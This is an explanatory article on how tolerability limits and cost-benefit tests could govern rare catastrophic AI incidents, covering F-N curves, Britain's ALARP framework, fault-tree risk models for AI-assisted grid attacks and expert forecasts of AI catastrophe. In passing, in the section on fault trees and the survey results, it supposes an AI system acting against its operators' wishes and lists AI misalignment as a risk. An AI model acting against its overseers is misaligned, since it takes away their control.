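# Tolerability limits and cost-benefit tests for rare catastrophic AI incidents

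## The decision and the two tests

Tolerability limits and cost-benefit tests are two ways of deciding how much risk to human life is too much. A tolerability limit is a level of risk above which an activity must change or stop, except in rare cases, however useful it is. A cost-benefit test compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Regulators of nuclear power stations, chemical works and flood defences have used both for decades. Governments and AI companies now need a similar method for catastrophic AI incidents, meaning single events, caused or made possible by an AI system, that kill many people. Laws and surveys differ on how many deaths make an incident catastrophic. Such an incident could be an attack on a power grid by criminals using an AI model, or an epidemic that terrorists started with a model's help.

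Much of the risk may depend on a few decisions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. In their example, a company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. The company accepts some increase in risk even if nobody records the figure. In 2024 they found no company that had set a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Some companies had instead adopted capability thresholds, which are model abilities that trigger extra safeguards. Progress since then looks uneven. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*,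 still describe the field's emerging safety practices as partly inconsistent with established risk management.

### Three invented hazards

Suppose a regulator or an AI company's safety team has a fixed budget to spend on three hazards. The figures are invented.

| Hazard (invented) | Events per year | Deaths per event | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
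| C | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The second column gives each hazard's frequency and the third its severity. Multiplying the two and adding up the results over all possible events gives expected deaths, which British regulators also call potential loss of life. By this measure, B and C are equally bad, and A is five times as bad as either.

The tie is odd because B and C are such different risks. Over a thousand years, B has about a 63% chance of producing at least one disaster and C has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, but a disaster from C would kill a thousand times as many people. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) rejected the formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare and ruinous scenario with a frequent and minor one, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They proposed that an analyst answer three questions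 instead: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage. Sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities from the worst end produces a curve. (An F-N curve is similar and plots yearly frequency against number of deaths.) The average is a single number calculated from that curve, and very different curves can have the same average.

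The spread of outcomes is one way to see the difference. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, compares a system with a 1 in 100 annual chance of killing one person with a system with a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing a hundred. Both average 0.01 deaths a year. For a chance p of exactly N deaths, the standard deviation is N√(p(1−p)), or about 0.1 deaths for the first system and 1 for the second. (The textbook gives roughly 0.1 for both because its variance formula uses N instead of N².) The same calculation gives about 32 deaths for B and 1,000 for C.

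Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls expected value a simple but insufficient definition of risk. It may serve a decision-maker who cares about average losses, but not a risk-averse one who gives more weight to the extremes. A regulator can treat B and C alike without being inconsistent, but that is a preference, and an analyst who reports only "one death a year" adopts it for the regulator without saying so. Paté-Cornell wants risk estimates to stay independent of preferences, which should enter only when somebody makes the decision.

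### Risk to a person and risk to a society

This literature distinguishes hazards from risks. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a hazard as a potential for harm and a risk as the chance that the harm reaches someone. The definitions come from *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how HSE reaches its decisions. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner. Likewise, a model that can help design a toxin is a hazard. The size of the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared.

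Kaplan and Garrick also separate frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and a probability is a numerical measure of someone's confidence. For hazard A, a few years of records would give a fair estimate of the frequency. Nobody can count events that happen once in a million years, so the figure for C is a statement of what an analyst believes about its frequency. Both tests need such figures as inputs.

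Individual risk is the yearly probability that the hazard kills a given person. TU Delft calculates it by multiplying the probability of an accident by the probability that the person dies if the accident happens. Societal risk relates how often events happen to how many people each one kills. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces both measures to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who saw them as two ways of valuing risk that often conflict.

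The expected number of deaths can rise while each individual's risk stays the same. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a technical fault that has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, and hardly anyone would notice. With ten million, it is 100 deaths a year, and there may well be public outrage.

The gap is even wider for catastrophes. If hazards A, B and C each threaten the same 50 million people equally, A gives each person a 1 in 10 million chance of death per year, and B and C each give 1 in 50 million. HSE uses 1 in a million as its guideline for an individual risk so low that it is "broadly acceptable". All three hazards fall well below this, including the one that could kill a million people at once. HSE notes that its upper limit for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, rarely constrains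 decisions in practice, and that society can be deeply concerned about hazards that pose quite low levels of risk to any individual.

The last basic term is the value of a statistical life, the money value that an appraisal gives to small reductions in risk that add up to one death prevented. It is not the price of a named person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) derives its figure from willingness to pay in this way. The department uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, a safeguard that entirely removed either hazard B or hazard C would be worth $14.2 million a year in lives saved.

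### One question about the activity, another about the safeguard

A regulator who applies a tolerability limit estimates the risk of an activity and forbids the activity if the estimate is above a level fixed in advance. Under a cost-benefit test, the regulator puts a money value on the harm that a safeguard would prevent and requires the safeguard if that value is high enough compared with the safeguard's cost.

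One example of a tolerability limit comes from American aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues think it is important to set the limit before estimating the risk, because a company that already has an estimate has every reason to declare it acceptable. They admit that a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* presents cost-benefit analysis as a way to assess how much society wants to devote to reducing the risk of death, given limited resources and competing demands.

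A regulator can infer little about one test from a pass on the other. A risk may be far below the limit even though a cheap safeguard against it has not been bought, or above the limit even though every available safeguard costs more than the value of the lives it would save. Meeting the limit also does not amount to approval. HSE says that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable": people tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit and are confident that somebody is controlling it properly.

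A dispute over American air pollution in early 2026 involved a similar distinction. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. The agency's cost-benefit analyses stem instead from presidential orders going back to the 1970s and 1980s. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on avoided illness and death, and critics accused it of pricing human life at zero. The decision changed the cost-benefit analysis but not the statutory duty. The parallel is loose, since these standards are not limits on deaths, but it shows how easily people mistake a change in one procedure for a change in the other.

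### Equity, utility and technology

HSE sorts the criteria that safety regulators use into three pure kinds, and finds fault with each when a regulator applies it to everything.

An equity-based criterion assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this usually means setting a maximum level of risk for any individual. If nobody can reduce the risk below that limit, the activity is unacceptable whatever its benefits. HSE reports the objection that regulators then often base decisions on worst-case scenarios that bear little resemblance to reality, and so systematically overestimate risks, alarm the public and achieve safety at disproportionate cost. This objection has some force for AI, because there are no past events against which to check a pessimistic guess about a hazard like C.

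Under a technology-based criterion, an operator satisfies the regulator by using state-of-the-art controls, whatever the circumstances. Nobody has to estimate the risk, but this criterion too can fail to balance costs against benefits. HSE gives the example of a furniture maker who would have to keep the workshop as clean as a medicines factory. A similar AI rule might require the developer of a small translation model to guard it as heavily as the most capable model in the world.

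A utility-based criterion compares the extra benefit of a safeguard with its net cost, in monetary terms. The regulator may tilt the comparison towards safety by requiring the safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE objects that this criterion cannot account for some people's view that certain hazards are morally wrong to entertain at all. Its more serious objection is that a pure utility test sets no upper limit on risk.

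The cost-benefit test sets no upper limit on deaths. In a hypothetical case, an AI service kills ten people a year, and the only available safeguard would halve the deaths at a cost of $100 million a year. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the safeguard is worth $71 million a year, so it fails the test and the service continues unchanged. If the deaths and the cost were both a hundred times larger, the service would kill a thousand people a year, and the safeguard would cost $10 billion a year and be worth $7.1 billion. It would still fail the test, and the service would still continue unchanged.

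A defender of the utility test can reasonably reply that closing the service is also a safeguard, to be weighed against what users would lose. At a thousand deaths a year, closure may well pass the test. This limits the number of deaths, but the limit rises with the benefits, so a service with large enough benefits could be allowed to kill any number of people. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable, either because harm is too likely or because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". The second ground is relevant to hazard C. Taken literally, it would rule out almost every powerful technology, since hardly any has zero chance of causing an extreme disaster. A regulator who wants to use it therefore has to specify what likelihood is low enough to accept.

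HSE treats fixed limits as a matter of equity, whereas Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds draw most strongly on the principle of utility, because they concern outcomes and general welfare. The two views conflict less once limits on individual risk are separated from limits on societal risk. Each person can claim a cap on individual risk as a right, but a cap on events that kill a million people protects nobody in particular, because any one person's risk under hazard C is already tiny. TU Delft likewise treats individual risk as a matter of distributive justice and societal risk as a matter of the total effect on society. A cap on rare mass deaths therefore needs more than an appeal to individual rights. It needs either HSE's claim about extreme consequences or some other reason to count one vast disaster as worse than the same number of separate deaths.

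HSE combines all three criteria. An equity-based limit rules out activities at the top of the risk scale. Below that limit, a utility-based criterion predominates, under the rule that operators must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Technology-based standards supplement the other two criteria throughout. The scheme grew out of a method HSE published in 1988 for nuclear power stations and later extended to other hazards. In June 2025, HSE announced that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and republishing the framework online, with no intent to change its principles.

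### Ranking risks, ranking safeguards and permitting an activity

Much of the disagreement over these tests comes from confusing three tasks: ranking hazards by size, ranking safeguards by how much harm each prevents per dollar, and deciding whether to permit an activity. The last is a yes-or-no decision about that activity alone.

The largest risk is not necessarily the one that should get the money. Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, argues that ranking risks is neither necessary nor sufficient for allocating resources well. He plots three hypothetical risks against the cost of reducing them. An extra dollar reduces the smallest risk most, because its curve falls most steeply, then the largest, and the middle one least. Similarly, hazard A, with five expected deaths a year, might deserve none of the next million dollars if nobody knows an affordable way to reduce it.

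The size of a risk also depends on where the analyst draws its boundaries. Hammitt points out that air pollution may rank high as a single item, while some of its components rank low when listed separately. Similarly, "AI-enabled cyberattack" could top a list as one item but drop from the top if the analyst splits it into attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids. Hammitt allows ranking by size as a shortcut when the largest risks also cost the least to reduce, per unit of reduction. This takes much less information because the analyst can leave out each safeguard's cost and effectiveness.

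Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, ran simulations under conditions chosen to favour simple formulas such as probability times impact. Spending by those formulas could achieve as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same money. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100%, except with budgets so small that they covered very few risks. These were stylised problems in which the safeguards did not interact, and real safeguards often do. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, showed that when the effects of safeguards are uncertain and correlated, working down any priority list can conflict with choosing the best set. For example, two filters that catch the same misuse of a model may both score well, even though the second adds little once the first is in place.

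In *Getting Our Priorities Straight* (2001), the legal scholar David Driesen finds a similar confusion in American debates about regulation. Setting priorities, he argues, means ordering tasks, choosing which to do, or dividing resources in ways that affect the order or the choice. How strict a standard should be is a separate matter. Critics such as Stephen Breyer pointed to rules that cost a great deal per life saved and concluded that the government had its priorities wrong. In Driesen's view, they had shown at most that some rules were too strict by a cost-benefit standard, and a cost-benefit test for each new rule would not improve the order of an agency's tasks. It might even slow the agency down. Under two statutes that required such a test, the EPA had regulated only a handful of substances, out of more than 10,000 potentially toxic chemicals that might need regulation.

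Whether a hazard is permitted does not depend on how it ranks by expected deaths or by lives saved per dollar. If hazard C breaches a limit, the regulator must act on it even though A causes more expected deaths and a safeguard against B would save more lives per dollar. Koessler and colleagues claim that risk thresholds also help with allocation, because a company can set the same threshold for cyberattacks and biological weapons and so avoid spending too much on one and neglecting the other. But they concede that a company could get the same benefit without a threshold by estimating the risks and spending accordingly.

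## Estimating how often AI incidents happen and how many they kill

An analyst can estimate the frequency of the invented hazard A by counting events. Ten years of records would contain about ten, which is usually enough for an estimate within about a third of the true frequency.

Counting past events cannot give a useful rate for the invented hazards B and C. If events happen at random, at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. An analyst who has seen no events in T years can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/T. After 30 years without an event, that limit is one event in ten years. Showing that hazard B happens no more than once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without an event, and the same test for hazard C would take three million. AI models also change every few months, so even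 a long record would mostly describe systems that nobody uses any more.

Engineers also have to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents that have never happened. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which means splitting the accident into steps, estimating how likely each step is and combining the results. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, according to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025).

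### Splitting a disaster into steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research group SaferAI, gives the most detailed procedure for estimating AI risk. The researchers first list scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations. The researchers then keep a small set of plausible scenarios, most of them with precedents, that covers the ways AI could help an attacker most.

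The estimate for each scenario covers the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Multiplying the first three gives the yearly frequency of successful attacks.

The chance of success is the hardest of these to estimate, and the team breaks it down with something close to a fault tree. The analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards to the events that could produce it. Where every one of several steps has to succeed, an "AND gate" multiplies their probabilities:

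P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Where any one of several routes is enough, an "OR gate" gives the chance that at least one works, provided the routes are independent:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

Such a tree could give the frequency of Hazard B. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten criminal groups each attack a power grid once every two years, or five attempts a year in total. A group can enter the operator's network by tricking an employee (a 12% chance) or through a software flaw (9%). The OR gate gives the chance of entry as 1 − 0.88 × 0.91, or about 20%. Once inside, a group has a 10% chance of reaching the control systems, and from there a 1% chance of causing a blackout long enough to kill a thousand people. The AND gate gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000 per attempt. At five attempts a year, that is 1 in 1,000 a year.

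The tree also shows which steps an AI model could affect. If a new model doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of reaching the controls, the frequency would quadruple to 1 in 250 a year. Murray and colleagues estimate each scenario first without AI and then with it, so they can report the difference. They keep the number of attackers separate from the number of attempts because AI could draw in less skilled people or let existing attackers work faster.

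Multiplying the probabilities of steps is risky when the steps share a cause. If two steps each succeed in 10% of attempts and are independent, both succeed in 1% of attempts. But if one group in ten is skilled enough to succeed at both every time, and the other nine always fail, both succeed in 10% of attempts, and the multiplied estimate is ten times too low. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by fixing the type of attacker in each scenario and making each probability conditional on the success of earlier steps, but they do not remove it. For example, more people would presumably attempt an attack that had become easier, and their method does not yet allow for this.

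A fault tree shows how a disaster could come about. An event tree traces the possible consequences of an initial event, so analysts can use it to estimate the range of deaths. For example, after a successful attack on the grid, there might be a 90% chance that the operator restores power within a week and 500 people die, and a 10% chance that the outage lasts much longer and 5,500 die, which still gives an average of 1,000 deaths.

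### Drawing the F-N curve

The analyst now has a list of outcomes, each with a yearly frequency and a number of deaths. Adding up the frequencies from the largest toll downwards, as in Kaplan and Garrick's curve, gives F(n), the yearly frequency of events that kill n or more people. For hazards A, B and C in their original form, the sum looks like this:

| Deaths, n | Invented hazards that kill n or more | F(n), events per year |
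|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000,000 | None | 0 |
| 1,001 to 1,000,000 | C | 0.000001 |
| 6 to 1,000 | B and C | 0.001001 |
| 1 to 5 | A, B and C | 1.001001 |

On a graph, this is a staircase that drops at five deaths, at a thousand and at a million. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the value by ten. On ordinary axes, B and C would be too low to see beside A. From B's corner of the staircase to C's, deaths rise a thousandfold and frequency falls about a thousandfold, so a line through the two corners has a slope of almost exactly −1. The slope reflects the fact that B and C have the same expected deaths.

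Expected deaths can also be calculated from the curve by adding up F(n) for every n from 1 upwards, because an event that kills N people counts once at every value of n from 1 to N. The sum is 5 × 1.001001 + 995 × 0.001001 + 999,000 × 0.000001, which is 7 deaths a year, the same as 5 + 1 + 1. The same estimates can therefore be used for both tests.

The range of possible death tolls affects the curve far more than it affects the average. If the analyst replaces B's fixed toll of 1,000 with the two outcomes from the event tree, expected deaths stay at 7 a year, but the frequency of events that kill more than 1,000 people, up to 5,500, rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 10,000. Entering only the average toll would therefore understate that frequency about a hundredfold.

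### Where the probabilities for AI come from

Most of the numbers in an AI risk model are expert judgements, because few real incidents have occurred. Murray and colleagues tie these judgements to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what a model can do. For example, they might ask an expert to estimate the chance that a criminal group could develop a particular kind of malware with access to an AI model that can solve a certain coding task but none harder. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating capability to probability. An analyst can then use a new model's benchmark score to read the probability off the curve, without convening the experts again.

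The experts follow a procedure called IDEA, in which they estimate alone, discuss their answers and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set of estimates. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for every quantity from these ranges and calculates the resulting risk using the tree. It does this many times to produce a spread of possible risks instead of one figure. Completing one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field under attack. The team has also tried using AI models as the experts.

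This approach addresses a criticism made in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) that most published estimates stop at a capability score, which is an input to a risk model.

Murray and colleagues asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after planting false figures and false reasons in three of them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this was only one reviewer and three errors. The AI estimators agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. When the AI estimators were given two different benchmarks of similar skills, their estimates of how much AI helps an attacker stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other. Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They would like to register predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps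 people, and to compare their models with records of real attacks. One of their models predicts a rise in ransomware attacks per attacker that security firms should be able to notice.

None of this yet yields a point on an F-N curve. The 2025 paper sets out the method, and the team published its cyber risk estimates separately, measuring harm in dollars. A deeper problem is that the experts' ranges express doubt about the average outcome and leave out the spread of outcomes around it. The team therefore thinks its method probably underestimates total risk where a few events cause most of the harm, and recommends modelling such extremes separately. These extremes make up the right-hand end of the F-N curve, where a limit on mass deaths applies. The team also assumes, for simplicity, that the tree includes every route to disaster. If the other estimates are right, the resulting frequency is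 too low by the amount that any missing routes would add.

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, doubt that traditional fault trees suit AI systems. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts and look up how often each one fails, as they can with the generators, lines and breakers of a power network. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody included in the fault tree. The objection seems weaker for misuse by people, where most of the steps lie outside the model, than for a system that acts against its operators' wishes.

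Their alternative is to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. This is less precise but better reflects what an assessor knows. Suppose the assessor multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it and the chance that harm follows. If each is known only to within a factor of ten, the product is known only to within a factor of a thousand, which is as large as the difference in frequency between hazards B and C.

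### A survey of 272 experts

Another way to get numbers is to ask experts about the outcome directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT, surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in late 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, by spreading probability over a five-point scale from negligible to catastrophic.

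The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%.

The experts also rated a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Every risk fell, but none fell below 5%. Dangerous capabilities dropped to 12%, as did weapons and cyberattacks, and these two stayed at the top of the list. The only other risks above 10% were environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. AI misalignment dropped to 9%, and competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, dropped from about 17% to 7%. The researchers deliberately kept the description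 of these efforts short and concede that different experts may have imagined different policies, so the drop is weak evidence for the effect of any particular safeguard.

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over five years corresponds to about 2.1% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 0.021). Plotting this figure at a million deaths would make just one of the 18 risks about 21,000 times as frequent as hazard C, with at least 21,000 expected deaths a year.

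The survey does not support that point on the graph, mainly because of its definition of "catastrophic". An outcome qualified if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per death. At $10 million per death, $100 billion is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths, or about 7,000 at the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million. An expert who gave a risk a 10% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking of a financial loss that kills nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm might not be equivalent.

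An F-N curve counts separate incidents, but several of the 24 risks, such as inequality and the centralisation of power, build up over years. Other risks overlap. An AI-assisted biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two would count it twice. The researchers did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and they describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

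MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's web page, states that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". For limits that count deaths, this is true only of the part of the 10% that comes from mass-death events. The survey did not measure that part, but it would not have to be large. If only a hundredth of the 10% came from events that kill a million people, such events would still be around 200 times as frequent as hazard C.

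Forecasts with a threshold in deaths alone come closer to what an F-N curve needs. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity (roughly 800 million people). For the period to 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. In September, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reported that four leading AI models gave median answers to a similar question of 0.01% within twelve months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The twelve-month figure would give a point at 800 million deaths and 1 in 10,000 a year. But the figure for 2030 works out at about 0.11% a year, some eleven times higher, so the models' answers imply that the risk will grow. An F-N curve for AI therefore needs a date, and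 the assumption of a constant yearly risk, which turned 10% into 2.1%, may be badly wrong.

The institute's forecasts of smaller incidents share the Delphi study's defect of combining deaths and damage in a single probability. The panel's experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. An analyst cannot tell from the 62% how likely either outcome is on its own.

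### Whether such estimates should guide policy

By the autumn of 2026, "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom, had become a mainstream term. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. In October the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reposted their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). They argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI cannot provide one. They do not object to forecasting in general, or to companies using these forecasts privately.

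A forecaster, they argue, has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to point to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to reason from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which no such theory exists. The third is personal judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, put it at close to zero.

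Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show whose forecasts of rare events to trust. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event with one who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%. The two forecasts differ only when the true probability is below 1%, where the usual scoring rules barely penalise an overestimate. If true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better under one common rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could put hazard C at 1 in 100, ten thousand times too high, and nobody could tell from the scores. But under the first rule, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens suffers an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure of a small probability does well to round it up.

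The argument also applies to the AI forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute justifies using them by noting that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. That result is evidence of skill on ordinary questions, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting an event with a probability of 0.01%.

Errors of this size matter because they carry over in full to the results of a cost-benefit analysis. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which makes almost any safeguard look worth its cost. At 0.0001%, the figure is 8,000. If nobody can tell which probability is right, the result mostly reflects the opinion of whoever supplied it.

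Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024) that critics make estimates too. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. They also favour policies that suit a range of estimates, and Hickman asks what range. A number at least lets other people see what the forecaster believes and how that belief changes with events. Hickman's example is the Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This shows the value of updating, but it is a poor answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, because they already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics.

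A regulator who declines to estimate how often a catastrophe would happen still has to decide whether to require safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $142 million a year and would prevent an event that kills a million people. If preventing each death is valued at $14.2 million, the safeguard is worth its cost if the event would otherwise happen more than once in 100,000 years. A regulator who rejects it on grounds of cost is acting as though the event is rarer than that, even without stating an estimate. In a comment on the AI Snake Oil newsletter, Aryeh Englander argued that if forecasts are unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that policies ought to be helpful on balance whether the risk is high or negligible.

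Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others must justify their numbers, while people who want to leave them alone need not. This is a respectable political principle, but it does not show that the risk is small. Their argument shows that neither test should use a single extinction probability as an input, but not that a regulator should treat the probability as zero, since some decision rules need only a range of probabilities.

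The objection is much weaker for other AI risks. It barely applies to a hazard like A, which produces a record within a few years, and it is only slightly stronger for cybercrime. The FBI counted almost $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast losses for 2026 of $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Anyone will soon be able to check these forecasts, although the total includes crimes that involve no AI and measures financial losses rather than deaths. There is less evidence about biological weapons. The lack of recent attacks puts an upper bound on the past rate, as Murray and colleagues note, and researchers can test some of the steps by measuring how much an AI model helps people in a laboratory.

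In November 2026, two writers in Breakthrough Journal who share the distrust of P(doom) argued for this kind of scrutiny of actual pathways and against using extinction as the standard. They wrote that a nuclear war AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if humanity survived it. Lowering the threshold from extinction to mass death brings in more hazards whose steps are known, but the far end of the F-N curve still cannot be observed. For terrorism, an analyst can fit a line to the sizes of past attacks and extend it to larger ones. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few deaths from AI to fit such a line. A line fitted to today's deaths would also describe today's technology, not the systems people are worried about.

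## Setting a limit on mass deaths and checking a system against it

A regulator who wants to limit mass deaths can draw a second line on the graph of a system's F-N curve and require the curve to stay on or below it. The usual formula for this limit line is

C(n) = L/n^α

Here C(n) is the highest tolerable frequency of events that kill n or more people, L sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. Taking logarithms gives log C(n) = log L − α log n, so the line is straight on logarithmic axes and has a slope of −α. *Tolerability of societal risk criteria* reports that F-N charts, which use this method, are the most widely used criteria for societal risk among authorities that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions.

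### Anchor, slope and cut-off

Drawing a limit line requires choosing its height, its slope and where it stops. In TU Delft's textbook, the height is L, the tolerable frequency of events that kill at least one person. A regulator can also agree on another point on the line, called an anchor, and calculate L from it.

The slope determines how much rarer a larger disaster has to be. If α is 1, events that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and TU Delft calls the line risk neutral. If α is 2, they must be a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls that line risk averse and attributes it to the public's dislike of large death tolls. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency multiplied by deaths equals L at every point on the neutral line. A hazard that has only one possible death toll and just touches this line therefore causes L expected deaths a year, wherever it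 touches.

A cut-off is a point beyond which the regulator stops applying the line. It can be a frequency below which the regulator ignores accidents, or a death toll above which it forbids the activity, however rare such an accident would be. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for Dutch municipalities and provinces, contains two milder cut-offs. Dutch societal risk covers only accidents that kill ten or more people, and the danger zones around hazardous sites leave out incidents rarer than one in a billion a year. When the guide was written, officials were still discussing whether to change that figure to one in 100 million.

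### The British line and Canvey Island

Britain's line starts from a single point. HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. With α = 1, this gives L = 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01, and the line is

C(n) = 0.01/n

The limit is therefore 1 in 1,000 a year for ten or more deaths and 1 in 100,000 a year for a thousand or more. HSE's 2001 document gives only the point and refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend it. The slope of −1 appears in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's guidance for inspectors judging safety reports from major chemical sites. HSE has since withdrawn that guidance.

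The point comes from a dispute over Canvey Island, on the Thames. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an engineering handbook, the dispute began with a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery in the area. HSE commissioned a study of the danger from the existing and planned installations, and published the first report in 1978. Parliament discussed the findings, and after the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE later based its limit on that judgement.

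The anchor is therefore a record of one political decision about one place. It has some authority because ministers accepted a risk that somebody had estimated and published. But they were deciding about existing installations, which would have been expensive to close. HSE applies different criteria to proposed housing near a chemical plant, since refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little. An AI regulator might similarly distinguish between a model that millions of people already use and one not yet released.

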